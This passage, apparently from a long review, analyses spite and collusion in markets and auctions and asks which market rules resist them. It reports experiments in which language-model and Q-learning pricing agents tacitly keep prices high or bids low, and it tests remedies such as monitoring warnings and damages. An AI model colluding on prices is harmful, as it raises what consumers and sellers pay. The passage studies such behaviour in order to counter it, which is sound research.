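Spite removes the whole margin only if the goods are identical. In the market of Calvano and colleagues, where the goods differ slightly, two sellers with α = 1 would charge 1.25 in a one-shot equilibrium, which is less than the 1.47 that profit-seekers would charge but above the cost of 1.

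With more than two firms and identical goods, the price falls to cost if each firm tries to beat its rivals' average profit. If each firm tries to maximize its own profit minus its rivals' total profit, three firms in the example would each make 30 units and sell them at 10, far below cost. Each would lose 900, but the difference it is maximizing would be positive 900, because its two rivals would lose 1,800 between them.

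### Meeting again and again

In repeated price competition, spite also makes cheating more attractive. Take the earlier example of two sellers of an identical good who see each other's prices and split a profit of π until one undercuts, after which both price at cost for good. Now give both the same α between 0 and 1. Each values the high price at (1 − α)π/2 per period, because it dislikes its rival's half. Undercutting is still worth nearly π, since the rival then earns nothing. Keeping to the high price is worthwhile if

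((1 − α)π/2)/(1 − δ) ≥ π, or δ ≥ (1 + α)/2.

The threshold is 1/2 for profit-seekers, as before, and 3/4 at α = 0.5. A harsher punishment would not lower it, because a seller that prices at cost always gets at least zero by its own measure. The same condition applies to repeated first-price auctions between two bidders who both value the item at 1 and split the wins at a low bid. In these auctions, π is 1 minus the bid, and the punishment is to bid the full value.

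Moderate spite therefore doesn't necessarily break up a cartel of patient sellers. Two sellers of identical goods could still collude at any α up to 0.9 if δ is 0.95, the value Calvano and colleagues used.

At α = 1, however, collusion is impossible at any δ below 1. One seller maximises π₁ − π₂ and the other π₂ − π₁. These objectives always add up to zero, so no agreement can raise both.

This holds only if both sellers are fully spiteful. If their weights are α₁ and α₂ and they can divide the customers as they like, the lowest workable threshold is

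δ ≥ (1 + α₁)(1 + α₂)/(2 + α₁ + α₂).

A seller with α = 1 can therefore collude with a profit-seeker if δ is at least 2/3. The spiteful seller must receive two thirds of the profit because it has more to gain from cheating.

Matsumura and Matsushima (2012), in *Competitiveness and Stability of Collusive Behavior*, also find that concern for relative performance makes collusion less stable. They find it less stable when firms choose quantities than when they choose prices, but this seems to depend on the details of the market. In the examples here, it holds only for α below about 0.07. At α = 0.5, firms that choose quantities and punish cheating by returning to the one-shot equilibrium need a δ of only 0.61 to sustain collusion, compared with 0.75 for firms that choose prices.

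### A third agent

With three agents, two can gain at the third's expense. Suppose each of three sellers tries to maximise its own profit minus the average of its rivals' profits, and two of them save 2 each by sharing delivery vans. Each partner's score rises by 2 − (2 + 0)/2 = 1, and the third seller's falls by 2. The three scores still add up to zero, but the partners have a reason to cooperate. With only two sellers, the same deal would leave both scores unchanged.

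Raising the price is a poor way for two agents to gain on a third, because the third benefits too. In the quantity example, three firms that each try to beat the average produce 20 units each and sell at cost. If two of them cut their output to 15 units each, the price rises to 50. They earn 150 each, but the third earns 200 and moves ahead. In an auction, two bidders would do better to stop bidding against each other while still bidding against the third.

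Learning agents may not form such partnerships on their own. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) reports that standard agents that learned independently failed to form alliances in games of this type. Agents that could make contracts with each other did learn to form alliances, and they outperformed agents without contracts in a simple model of economic competition.

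### Learning sellers that mind being behind

Han tested a related idea in the market of Calvano and colleagues. The sellers were Q-learners whose reward was still their own profit, but Han changed which past experiences they learned from. Each seller counted how often a rival out-earned it after it chose a given price in a given situation. It also stored recent periods and drew some of them to learn from again, with a parameter λ setting how the count affected the draw. With a positive λ, a seller more often replayed choices after which rivals had often earned more, which Han interprets as tolerance of being outperformed. With a negative λ, it replayed them less often, which Han interprets as aversion.

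Two tolerant sellers (λ = 0.02) averaged 0.83 on the profit scale where 0 is the one-shot equilibrium and 1 is monopoly. With λ at only −0.002, most of the ten runs scored below zero, an outcome Han describes as competitive. Full relative-profit rewards would probably push scores much further below zero, since two sellers with α = 1 would score about −0.9 in equilibrium.

Adding sellers also had a large effect. Three sellers with λ = 0.02 scored only 0.05. Raising λ to 0.1 brought their score to 0.55, and six sellers with λ = 0.2 scored 0.47. When Han replaced the Q-learners' tables with neural networks, the sellers ended up near the one-shot equilibrium even at λ = 0, so there was no collusion for aversion to being behind to break up.

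The reward never changed in these experiments, so they show that learning more from some experiences than from others can create or break up collusion, but they do not test the formula δ ≥ (1 + α)/2. Adding a comparison with rivals to the reward can also encourage collusion if the designer chooses the wrong comparison. Han reports that inequity aversion, which includes differences between agents' rewards in the objective, led to prices above the competitive level. One possible reason is that inequity aversion may also penalize an agent for being ahead, which removes some of the gain from undercutting.

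*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (2025) does change the objective. Its agents are market makers, which post prices for buying and selling an asset and earn the gap between them, called the spread. An agent that competed against another in a zero-sum setting aggressively captured orders and narrowed the average spread, which helped the people trading. A more self-interested agent also won the largest share of the market, but reduced the other agents' rewards less.

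### Spite without a motive

Relative profit can matter even if no agent cares about it, because people or markets may select agents that do better than their rivals. *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* (Schaffer, 1989) showed that when firms are large enough to affect one another, those that survive competition need not behave as if they maximise profit, contrary to an argument associated with Milton Friedman. Giving up some profit lowers a firm's own chance of survival, but if doing so hurts its rivals more, the firm is still more likely to survive than they are.

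Suppose two firms earn 10 each, and one of them starts doing something that costs it 1 and its rival 3. It now earns 9 and the rival earns 7. If investors close the less profitable firm and open a copy of the other, both firms will do the harmful thing, and each will earn 10 − 1 − 3 = 6. Either firm could raise its profit to 7 by stopping, but its rival would then earn 9, and investors would close the firm that stopped.

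If the action hurts only one rival, whether it spreads depends on the number of firms. With five firms, the four rivals lose an average of 3/4, which is less than the 1 that the harmful firm gives up, so the harmful firm falls behind and the practice dies out. With four firms, the two losses are equal. Biologists know this condition from W. D. Hamilton's work on spite in animals, which Schaffer applied to firms. If the action costs every rival 3, as a fall in the market price might, it spreads regardless of the number of firms.

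Copying has the same effect as closing the weaker firm. Vega-Redondo (1997), in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, showed that if firms choose quantities by copying whichever firm earned most, with occasional random experiments, the price ends up at cost. In the example above, two profit-seekers produce 20 units each and earn 400 each. If one tries 24, the price falls from 60 to 56. It earns 384, less than before, but its rival earns only 320. The rival therefore copies it, and both earn 288. The larger producer keeps earning more and being copied until each firm makes 30 units and the price equals cost. Beyond that point the larger producer loses more, so copying brings output back down.

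Firms that copy the leader end up where firms with α = 1 would. Vallee and Yildizoglu (2007), in *Convergence in Finite Cournot Oligopoly with Social and Individual Learning*, explain that a strategy survives this copying only if no firm could improve its profit relative to the average by changing its own output. This is also the equilibrium condition for firms trying to beat the average. Schipper (2001), in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, extends Vega-Redondo's result to other games, including contests in which rivals spend money to win a prize.

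### Whose profits do agents compare?

An agent that learns only from its own results does not make these comparisons. In *An Illustration of the Essential Difference between Individual and Social Learning*, Vriend (2000) simulated firms with genetic algorithms. These algorithms keep a set of strategies, copy the more profitable ones, and recombine and randomly alter them. When the firms shared one set of strategies, the price went to cost, but when each firm had its own set, output settled at the profit-seeking equilibrium.

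*Revisiting Individual Evolutionary Learning in the Cobweb Model* (Arifovic and Maschek, 2006) re-examined these simulations and questioned how far the results depended on Vriend's algorithm and costs. Vallee and Yildizoglu found that firms learning separately can also drive the price to cost when each firm judges alternative outputs by the last market price, as though its own output could not change that price. A price near cost therefore doesn't by itself show that agents were selected for beating their rivals.

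Memory can also protect profits. If the firm that tried 24 remembers earning 400 at an output of 20, it will see that 384 is worse and return to 20. *Cooperation through Imitation* (Bergin and Bernhardt, 2006) shows how agents that copy the actions with the best average record over a longer history can come to cooperate instead.

Experiments with people have produced both competition and collusion. In *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior* (Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues, 2010), the competitive outcome predicted people's behavior well even when firms had unequal costs, although in theory Vega-Redondo's result fails if costs differ even slightly. *From Imitation to Collusion* describes a much longer experiment, in which people played for 1,200 periods and saw every firm's output and profit. Their markets became highly competitive within 50 periods. After 100 periods, output began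 to fall and eventually went far below the profit-seeking level, so a short experiment would have missed the collusion.

### Many separate markets

Selection can favour collusion if firms in many separate markets compete for the same investment. *Keeping up with the Joneses* (Dixon, 2000) models an economy of many two-firm markets. A firm that earns at least the average profit across the economy keeps its strategy, and one that earns less tries another.

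The harmful action from the earlier example dies out here. Suppose that in half of the markets neither firm uses it and both earn 10, and in the other half both use it and earn 6. The average is 8, so only the firms that earn 6 have to change. A firm that harms a peaceful rival earns 9, but the rival earns 7 and also starts to experiment, so the advantage is unlikely to last. Pairs that have stopped harming each other are never below average and never change. As they become more common, the average rises above 9, so even a firm that is beating its rival has to try something else, and eventually all the firms earn 10.

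Dixon proves that collusion spreads to almost every market under fairly general conditions. The two firms in a market must be able to reach their highest joint profit while earning equal amounts, and some markets must become collusive at some point. Firms must eventually expect at least the average profit, but no more than a colluding firm earns. When they experiment, they must have some chance of trying every strategy. Firms that always switched to the best reply to their current rival would never discover collusion, but with even a little randomness they could. The proof does not show how long this takes.

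### Leaderboards and tournaments

For artificial agents, the format of a contest determines which kind of selection applies. In a knockout tournament, an agent only has to finish ahead of its opponent, so giving up 1 unit of profit to reduce the opponent's by 3 always helps. In a league where every agent plays every other once and is ranked by total profit, this helps only if there are few entrants. With ten entrants, an agent that does this in every match loses 9 in total, while each of the others loses only 3. With three entrants, the agent loses 2 and the others lose 3 each.

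Many leaderboards do not reward spite. In Visa's benchmark, the language models don't compete with one another, so a model that gave up profit to hurt its rule-based competitors would only lower its own ranking. By contrast, several models share one market in Andon Labs' competitive vending simulation, so a model can move up by reducing another's balance.

A firm that chooses its pricing software by results may select for price wars if it keeps whichever program beats a nearby competitor. If it instead keeps whichever earns the most across shops in many towns, it may select for programs that keep prices high alongside their local rivals, even though neither the firm nor the programmer intended to collude.

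## Which market rules withstand spite and collusion?

Sellers and regulators usually cannot choose the goals of bidders' software, but they can choose the rules of the market. Some rules leave a spiteful agent little power to reduce its rivals' profits, and others make it harder for agents to jointly keep bids low or prices high.

### What a losing bid can do

In a second-price auction, the winner pays the highest losing bid, so a losing bidder can raise the winner's price. In a first-price auction, a bidder can hurt a rival only by winning in its place.

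Aradhye, Lagziel and Solan (2025), in *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents*, study bidders who put their own profit first and reduce a rival's profit only when doing so does not affect their own. They argue that this describes firms better than a spite weight does, because shareholders would not accept a loss just to cause a rival a larger one. In a sealed second-price auction with private values, such a bidder would bid its value, since any higher bid might win at a loss. If it knew that a higher bid could not win, it would bid more to raise the price the winner pays.

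In a second-price auction for one item, a bidder that wants only profit does best to bid what the item is worth to it, however spiteful the other bidders are. According to *Approaching Utopia* (2012), the mere idea of spite can give bidders a reason not to bid truthfully, even if none of them is spiteful. That claim is too strong for profit-seekers in this simple auction, but it is closer to the truth in the more complicated auctions that governments have used to sell radio spectrum.

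### Free harm in spectrum auctions

A combinatorial clock auction sells many licences at once, in two phases. *Strategic Complexities in the Combinatorial Clock Auction* (Gretschko, Knapek and Wambach, 2012) describes a simplified version. In the clock phase, the auctioneer announces prices, bidders state how many licences they want, and prices rise until demand no longer exceeds supply. The auctioneer awards licences only after the supplementary phase, in which bidders make sealed bids on as many packages as they like. The auctioneer then picks the combination of bids with the highest total, accepting at most one from each bidder.

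Each winner pays the amount by which its presence lowers the total of the others' winning bids. With two bidders, A and B, who win two of four identical licences each, A pays

B's bid for four licences − B's bid for two.

A bidder's choices in the first phase cap its bids in the second. If it cut its demand when the price was p, it can then bid at most p more for each extra licence in the larger package.

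Suppose A values its first, second, third and fourth licences at 12, 11, 6 and 4, and B values them at 12, 11, 5 and 3. If both state their demand honestly, the clock stops at a price of 6 and each bidder wins two licences. A pays 5 + 3 = 8, and B pays 6 + 4 = 10.

Now suppose B demands all four licences until A cuts its demand to two, and only then cuts its own. B's cap rises because it gave up both extra licences at a price of 6 each. It can now bid 12 more for four licences than for two, and A pays 12. If B had bid honestly in the clock phase, its cap would have limited A's payment to 8. B still wins two licences and pays 10 either way. *On the clock of the combinatorial clock auction* (Janssen and Kasberger, 2019) likewise finds that bidders can raise a rival's costs only if they first overstate their demand.

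The caps on bids in combinatorial clock auctions were meant to keep bidders honest. Janssen and Karamychev (2016) show in *Spiteful bidding and gaming in combinatorial clock auctions* that the caps also let a bidder know for certain that some bids above its value cannot win. Loosening the caps would make such bids risky again, but Gretschko and colleagues explain that honest bidders could then lose packages they thought they had secured.

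Spite also changes how other bidders behave. Gretschko and colleagues show that a bidder facing a spiteful rival can gain by understating its demand, which leaves less room for riskless bids. Janssen and Kasberger prove that if bidders prefer their rivals to pay more, other things being equal, no equilibrium both reveals every bidder's strength in the clock phase and gives the licences to those who value them most. Strong bidders hide their strength because a rival could use it against them. When bidders are uncertain enough about one another, every equilibrium is inefficient, whereas the same auction without a clock phase always has an efficient one. *Are Dynamic Vickrey Auctions Practical?* (Levin and Skrzypacz, 2014) also finds equilibria in which bidders overstate demand, understate it or engage in predation.

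Real auctions show signs of this. Aradhye and colleagues report that Sunrise paid 34% more than Swisscom for an inferior package in Switzerland's 2012 auction. In Israel's 2020 auction, Cellcom paid 30% more than Pelephone for an inferior package, and its chief executive said the others had chosen to hurt it. A court rejected Cellcom's appeal. Unequal payments are weak evidence, though, because in the example B pays 25% more than A for the same package when both are honest.

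Austria's 2013 auction is better evidence. According to Janssen and Kasberger, most supplementary bids there were for very large packages that were unlikely to win, and the winners paid about as much as the final clock prices. Honest bidders who value each extra licence less than the one before should pay less than those prices, as A and B do when they pay 8 and 10 for licences priced at 12. Ofcom, the British regulator, has named "risk-free bids" as a problem with the format.

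### A bonus for every bidder

Bartling and Netzer remove a bidder's power over its rivals' payoffs by changing how bidders earn their profit. Their externality-robust auction is a first-price auction in which every bidder, winner or loser, also receives a bonus that rises with its own bid. For two bidders with uniform values between 0 and 1, the bonus for a bid of b is b²/2. A bidder with value 0.6, facing a rival that bids its value, expects

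b(0.6 − b) + b²/2 = 0.6b − b²/2.

This is largest at b = 0.6, where it equals 0.18, the same as in a second-price auction without spite. The seller's expected revenue is also the same, because the winner pays 2/3 on average and the two bonuses add up to 1/3 on average.

A winner that bids its value makes nothing on the item. All its profit comes from the bonus, which no rival can change. A spiteful bidder therefore cannot hurt a rival that bids its value, and the spiteful bidder's own best reply is to bid its value too, whatever its α. This protection fails if the rival bids below its value. For example, a rival with value 0.9 that bids 0.7 would make 0.2 on the item by winning, and a spiteful bidder can take that away by outbidding it.

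Bartling and Netzer tested the design on 272 people, with two bidders per auction, values from 1 to 100, and 24 rounds. Some bid against other people, and the rest bid against a computer that replayed bids from the earlier sessions. This is close to the test of spite that Morgan and colleagues had proposed.

| Auction | Average overbid against people | Average overbid against a computer |
|---|---|---|
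| Second-price | 5.1 | 1.9 |
| Externality-robust | −0.4 | 0.1 |

Replacing the human rival removed more than half of the overbidding in the second-price auction, so concern about the rival's payoff probably caused much of it. The remaining 1.9 points must have another cause, such as error or enjoyment of winning. In the externality-robust auction, average overbidding was almost zero with either kind of rival.

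Individual bids varied more in the externality-robust auction than in the second-price auction, perhaps because the best bid there depends on what the rival does. The bidder with the higher value won about 90% of the time in both formats. The seller earned 34.0 points per auction in the externality-robust format, about what honest bidding would bring in, and 38.0 in the second-price format, where overbidding raised the price.

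The seller also has to know the distribution of bidders' values to set the bonus. If high values are rare, the bonus for high bids has to be so large that the seller can lose money when two high-value bidders meet.

### Earning the most from spiteful bidders

Tang and Sandholm ask which auction would earn a seller the most from spiteful bidders. They start from Myerson's solution for profit-seekers. The seller asks for each bidder's value v and converts it into an adjusted value,

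v − (1 − F(v))/f(v),

where F(v) is the probability that a value is at most v, and f(v) is the density of values at v. The subtracted term reflects the profit that the seller must leave to bidders so that they do not understate their values. The item goes to the bidder with the highest adjusted value, if that is above zero. For uniform values the adjusted value is 2v − 1, so the seller keeps the item unless someone values it above 0.5.

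Tang and Sandholm keep this structure but generalise the adjusted value. If the seller leaves each of two bidders one more unit of profit, each bidder's payoff rises by only 1 − α, because it dislikes the other's gain. If α is below 1 and a bidder that stays out gets a fixed payoff, the adjusted value for uniform values is therefore v − (1 − v)/(1 − α). The seller should then keep the item unless someone values it above 1/(2 − α), which is 0.67 at α = 0.5.

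In Tang and Sandholm's auction, bidders pay even when the seller keeps the item, which makes sense if each is glad that its rival did not get it. The seller also sometimes subsidises the losers when a bidder wins. Their result is a proof rather than an experiment, and a seller would need to know how spiteful the bidders are to use the auction. Bartling and Netzer's auction is meant for sellers who lack that knowledge, and they accept that one tailored to known preferences could earn more.

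### Fixed offers in a fixed order

Aradhye and colleagues require stronger guarantees. An honest bidder must never lose money, and bidding honestly must be its best strategy even if it knows everyone's value. The equilibrium must also be "spite-free", meaning that no bidder can lower a rival's payoff without lowering its own or helping someone else.

The second-price auction fails because a loser can raise the winner's price, and the first-price auction fails because a loser who learns that the winning bid was below its own value will wish it had bid higher.

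They prove that only one kind of rule meets all these conditions. The seller puts the bidders in a fixed order and offers each in turn the item at a price set in advance, and the first to accept gets it. No bid can affect anyone's price, so a loser cannot change what the winner pays. The result does not apply to the externality-robust auction, because honest bidding there is best only on average. A bidder with value 0.6 who knew that its rival was bidding 0.1 would bid just above 0.1 instead of 0.6.

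Fixed offers cannot treat bidders equally, because someone has to be offered the item first, and they cannot guarantee that the highest bidder wins. Aradhye and colleagues show that if a rule must also meet either requirement, the only option left is never to sell the item.

For uniform values, the price that earns the most from the last bidder is 1/2. Each earlier bidder's price is (1 + t²)/2, where t is the next bidder's price. With two bidders, the first is offered the item at 0.625 and the second at 0.5. Expected revenue is 0.39, compared with 0.42 in a second-price auction with the best minimum price and no spite. The item goes unsold 31% of the time, and about 8% of the time it goes to the bidder who values it less. With five bidders, expected revenue is 0.60, compared with 0.67. The gap eventually closes as the number of bidders grows.

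Fixed offers do not stop a bidder from overpaying to harm its rival. If the first bidder declines, the second makes an expected profit of 0.125. A first bidder rewarded for its own profit minus its rival's (α = 1) would therefore pay up to 0.625 to keep the second from getting an item worth only 0.5 to the first.

The result is also harder to extend to sales of several different items, because a bidder that is indifferent between two of them can take the one its rival wants. Aradhye and colleagues find a spite-free rule for identical items when each additional item is worth no more to a bidder than the one before.

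### Information, minimum prices and extra bidders

Under collusion, each agent gains when the others hold back. One possible remedy is to change what bidders learn after each auction. Revealing the lowest bid that would have won made Banchio and Skrzypacz's Q-learners compete almost fully. However, Rawat's wider simulations did not support this remedy, and Fish and colleagues' GPT-4 bidders bid low even with this information.

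Language-model sellers charged less when they could not see their rival's prices, which suggests hiding rivals' bids in auctions. An auctioneer cannot easily do this while also telling bidders what they should have bid, because in a two-bidder auction the bid needed to win is the rival's bid. In a second-price auction, the same information could show a spiteful bidder how far it can raise a rival's price.

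Banchio and Skrzypacz also tried a minimum price of 0.2 in the first-price auction. The learners' final bids looked much as they had without the minimum, except that the lowest ones were cut off. The minimum ruled out the worst results for the seller but did not restore competition.

Adding a third bidder that bid at random between 0 and 1 did more. The two learners then mostly bid 0.60 or 0.65, above the 0.50 that would have maximized their combined earnings but far below the competitive bid of 0.95. If both bid 0.60, the random bidder wins 40% of the auctions and the average price is 0.68. Much of the extra revenue comes directly from the random bidder.

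### Warnings, damages and a random seller

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested three interventions on language-model sellers. The experiment used Fish and colleagues' two-seller market and two prompts, but replaced GPT-4 with DeepSeek-V3.1 (August 2025). The first prompt tells sellers not to undermine profitability, and the second mentions that undercutting increases sales volume.

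One intervention uses the prompt to warn sellers that the market is monitored. A second deducts expected damages from a seller's profit. The deduction grows the further and longer the seller has priced above the one-shot equilibrium. It also grows with the probability of detection, which depends on the current market price. Sellers see only their reduced profit, and their notes show no clear sign that they noticed a regulator. A third intervention adds a seller that sets random prices centred on 1.47, the one-shot price for two sellers.

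The table gives averages over the last 50 of 300 periods, with seven runs per prompt. The index is 0 at the one-shot equilibrium price and 1 at the monopoly price. For the random seller, Garra recalculates both benchmarks, which lowers the one-shot equilibrium price to about 1.38.

| Intervention | Price, first prompt | Index, first prompt | Price, second prompt | Index, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
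| None | 1.73 | 0.57 | 1.40 | −0.17 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 0.24 | 1.45 | −0.04 |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 0.08 | 1.43 | −0.09 |
| Random seller | 1.33 | −0.37 | 1.29 | −0.57 |

With the first prompt, the warning cut the excess over the one-shot price by more than half, but prices in six of the seven runs stayed above the one-shot level. Three runs stayed above it with damages, and none did with the random seller. By the end, the damages deducted averaged only under 5% of gross profit.

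With the second prompt, prices were slightly higher under the warning and under the damages, and the number of runs above the one-shot price rose from two to four with the warning. Seven runs are too few to tell whether these differences are due to chance. Garra calls the estimates exploratory, and the main significance tests compare the two prompts rather than treated and untreated markets.

The damages would also be hard to copy in a real market, since the regulator needs to know the one-shot and monopoly prices. The random seller is hard to justify because it has to take real customers, and it pushed prices below the equilibrium, which could drive sellers out. It sets prices without regard to the other sellers' prices, so they cannot coordinate with it. Adding another language model instead would not necessarily work as well. When Keppo and colleagues added a third DeepSeek seller to their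 market, the average price rose to 2.00.

### Simpler choices for language-model bidders

Some bad bids come from faulty reasoning rather than spite or collusion. The older models that Zhu and colleagues tested often bid below their value in second-price auctions because they reasoned as if they were in a first-price auction. A clock auction removed much of this error. The price rose in steps of $0.50, and bidders only had to decide whether to stay, without learning when others left.

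| Model | Average bid minus value, sealed second-price | Average exit price minus value, clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

An ascending clock auction makes the right choice easier to recognise. Suppose an item is worth $30 to a bidder and the price has reached $20. Leaving now earns nothing, while staying and planning to leave at $30 earns nothing at worst. The bidder can see that staying is safe without considering what each rival might do. Economists call a rule with this property obviously strategy-proof.

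Changing the description of a sealed auction also reduced bidding errors. Zhu and colleagues' prompt explained that a bidder either wins and pays the second-highest bid or loses and pays nothing. It added that the bid determines whether the bidder wins, not how much it pays. The average size of the error fell from $3.20 to $1.29, a larger improvement than the shorter reminder about payment achieved. Another rewording, which described the payment as a "price to win", did not help and left the average error at $3.55.

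The evidence for the two helpful descriptions is moderate. Both effects were significant as planned comparisons, but narrowly missed the usual threshold when Zhu and colleagues corrected for all 20 prompt changes they tried. Newer models already bid close to value under ordinary wording, so the descriptions can improve their bids less.

A simpler interface also doesn't reduce spiteful overbidding, since a spiteful bidder with one rival overbids by the same amount in a clock auction as in a sealed second-price auction. Spectrum auctions show that a clock can even help spiteful bidders if it reveals what rivals want.

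### First-price or second-price?

Spite raises the price more in the second-price auction than in the first-price auction, but Banchio and Skrzypacz's Q-learners kept bids low only in the first-price auction.

A seller who cared only about revenue would prefer the second-price auction on both counts, because spite raises the price. But bidders pay more, and over time some might stop taking part.

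How well the second-price auction resists low bids also depends on the bidding algorithm. Multiplicative-weights agents with unequal values paid less in second-price auctions than in first-price auctions.

Agents that can take turns may even find the second-price auction easier to rig. In a scheme that Banchio and Skrzypacz describe, the bidder whose turn it is bids 0.95 and the other bids 0.05. The winner pays only 0.05, but a partner who cheated by outbidding the winner would have to pay 0.95. A spiteful partner, however, could bid 0.90, still lose, and take away nearly all of the winner's profit. The winner would see the price and could retaliate, so the scheme needs partners who either do not mind each other's gains or fear retaliation.

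Charging the winner a mixture of the highest and second-highest bids does not easily prevent both collusion and spite. Q-learners competed fully only when the mixture was close to the second-highest bid, and a spiteful loser can then still raise the price, because the losing bid sets most of it. The externality-robust auction deals with spite but not with cartels, because two bidders can both bid almost nothing, or both bid 1 and get the whole price back in bonuses. Fixed offers do better against low bids, since bidders cannot lower a price by agreeing to bid less, but they leave some items unsold.

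The remedies rest on different kinds of evidence.

| Remedy | Aimed at | Evidence from these studies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Externality-robust auction | Spite | Proof and an experiment with people | Relies on rivals bidding their values |
| Revenue-maximising auction | Spite | Proof | Seller must know how spiteful bidders are |
| Fixed offers in order | Costless spite | Proof | Unsold items, unequal treatment |
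| Revealing the lowest winning bid | Low bids | Simulations with learning algorithms | Results conflict |
| Warning, damages or random seller | High prices | Seven runs per prompt with one language model | Small samples, hard to apply |
| Clock or clearer description | Errors | Experiments with four older language models | No protection against spite |
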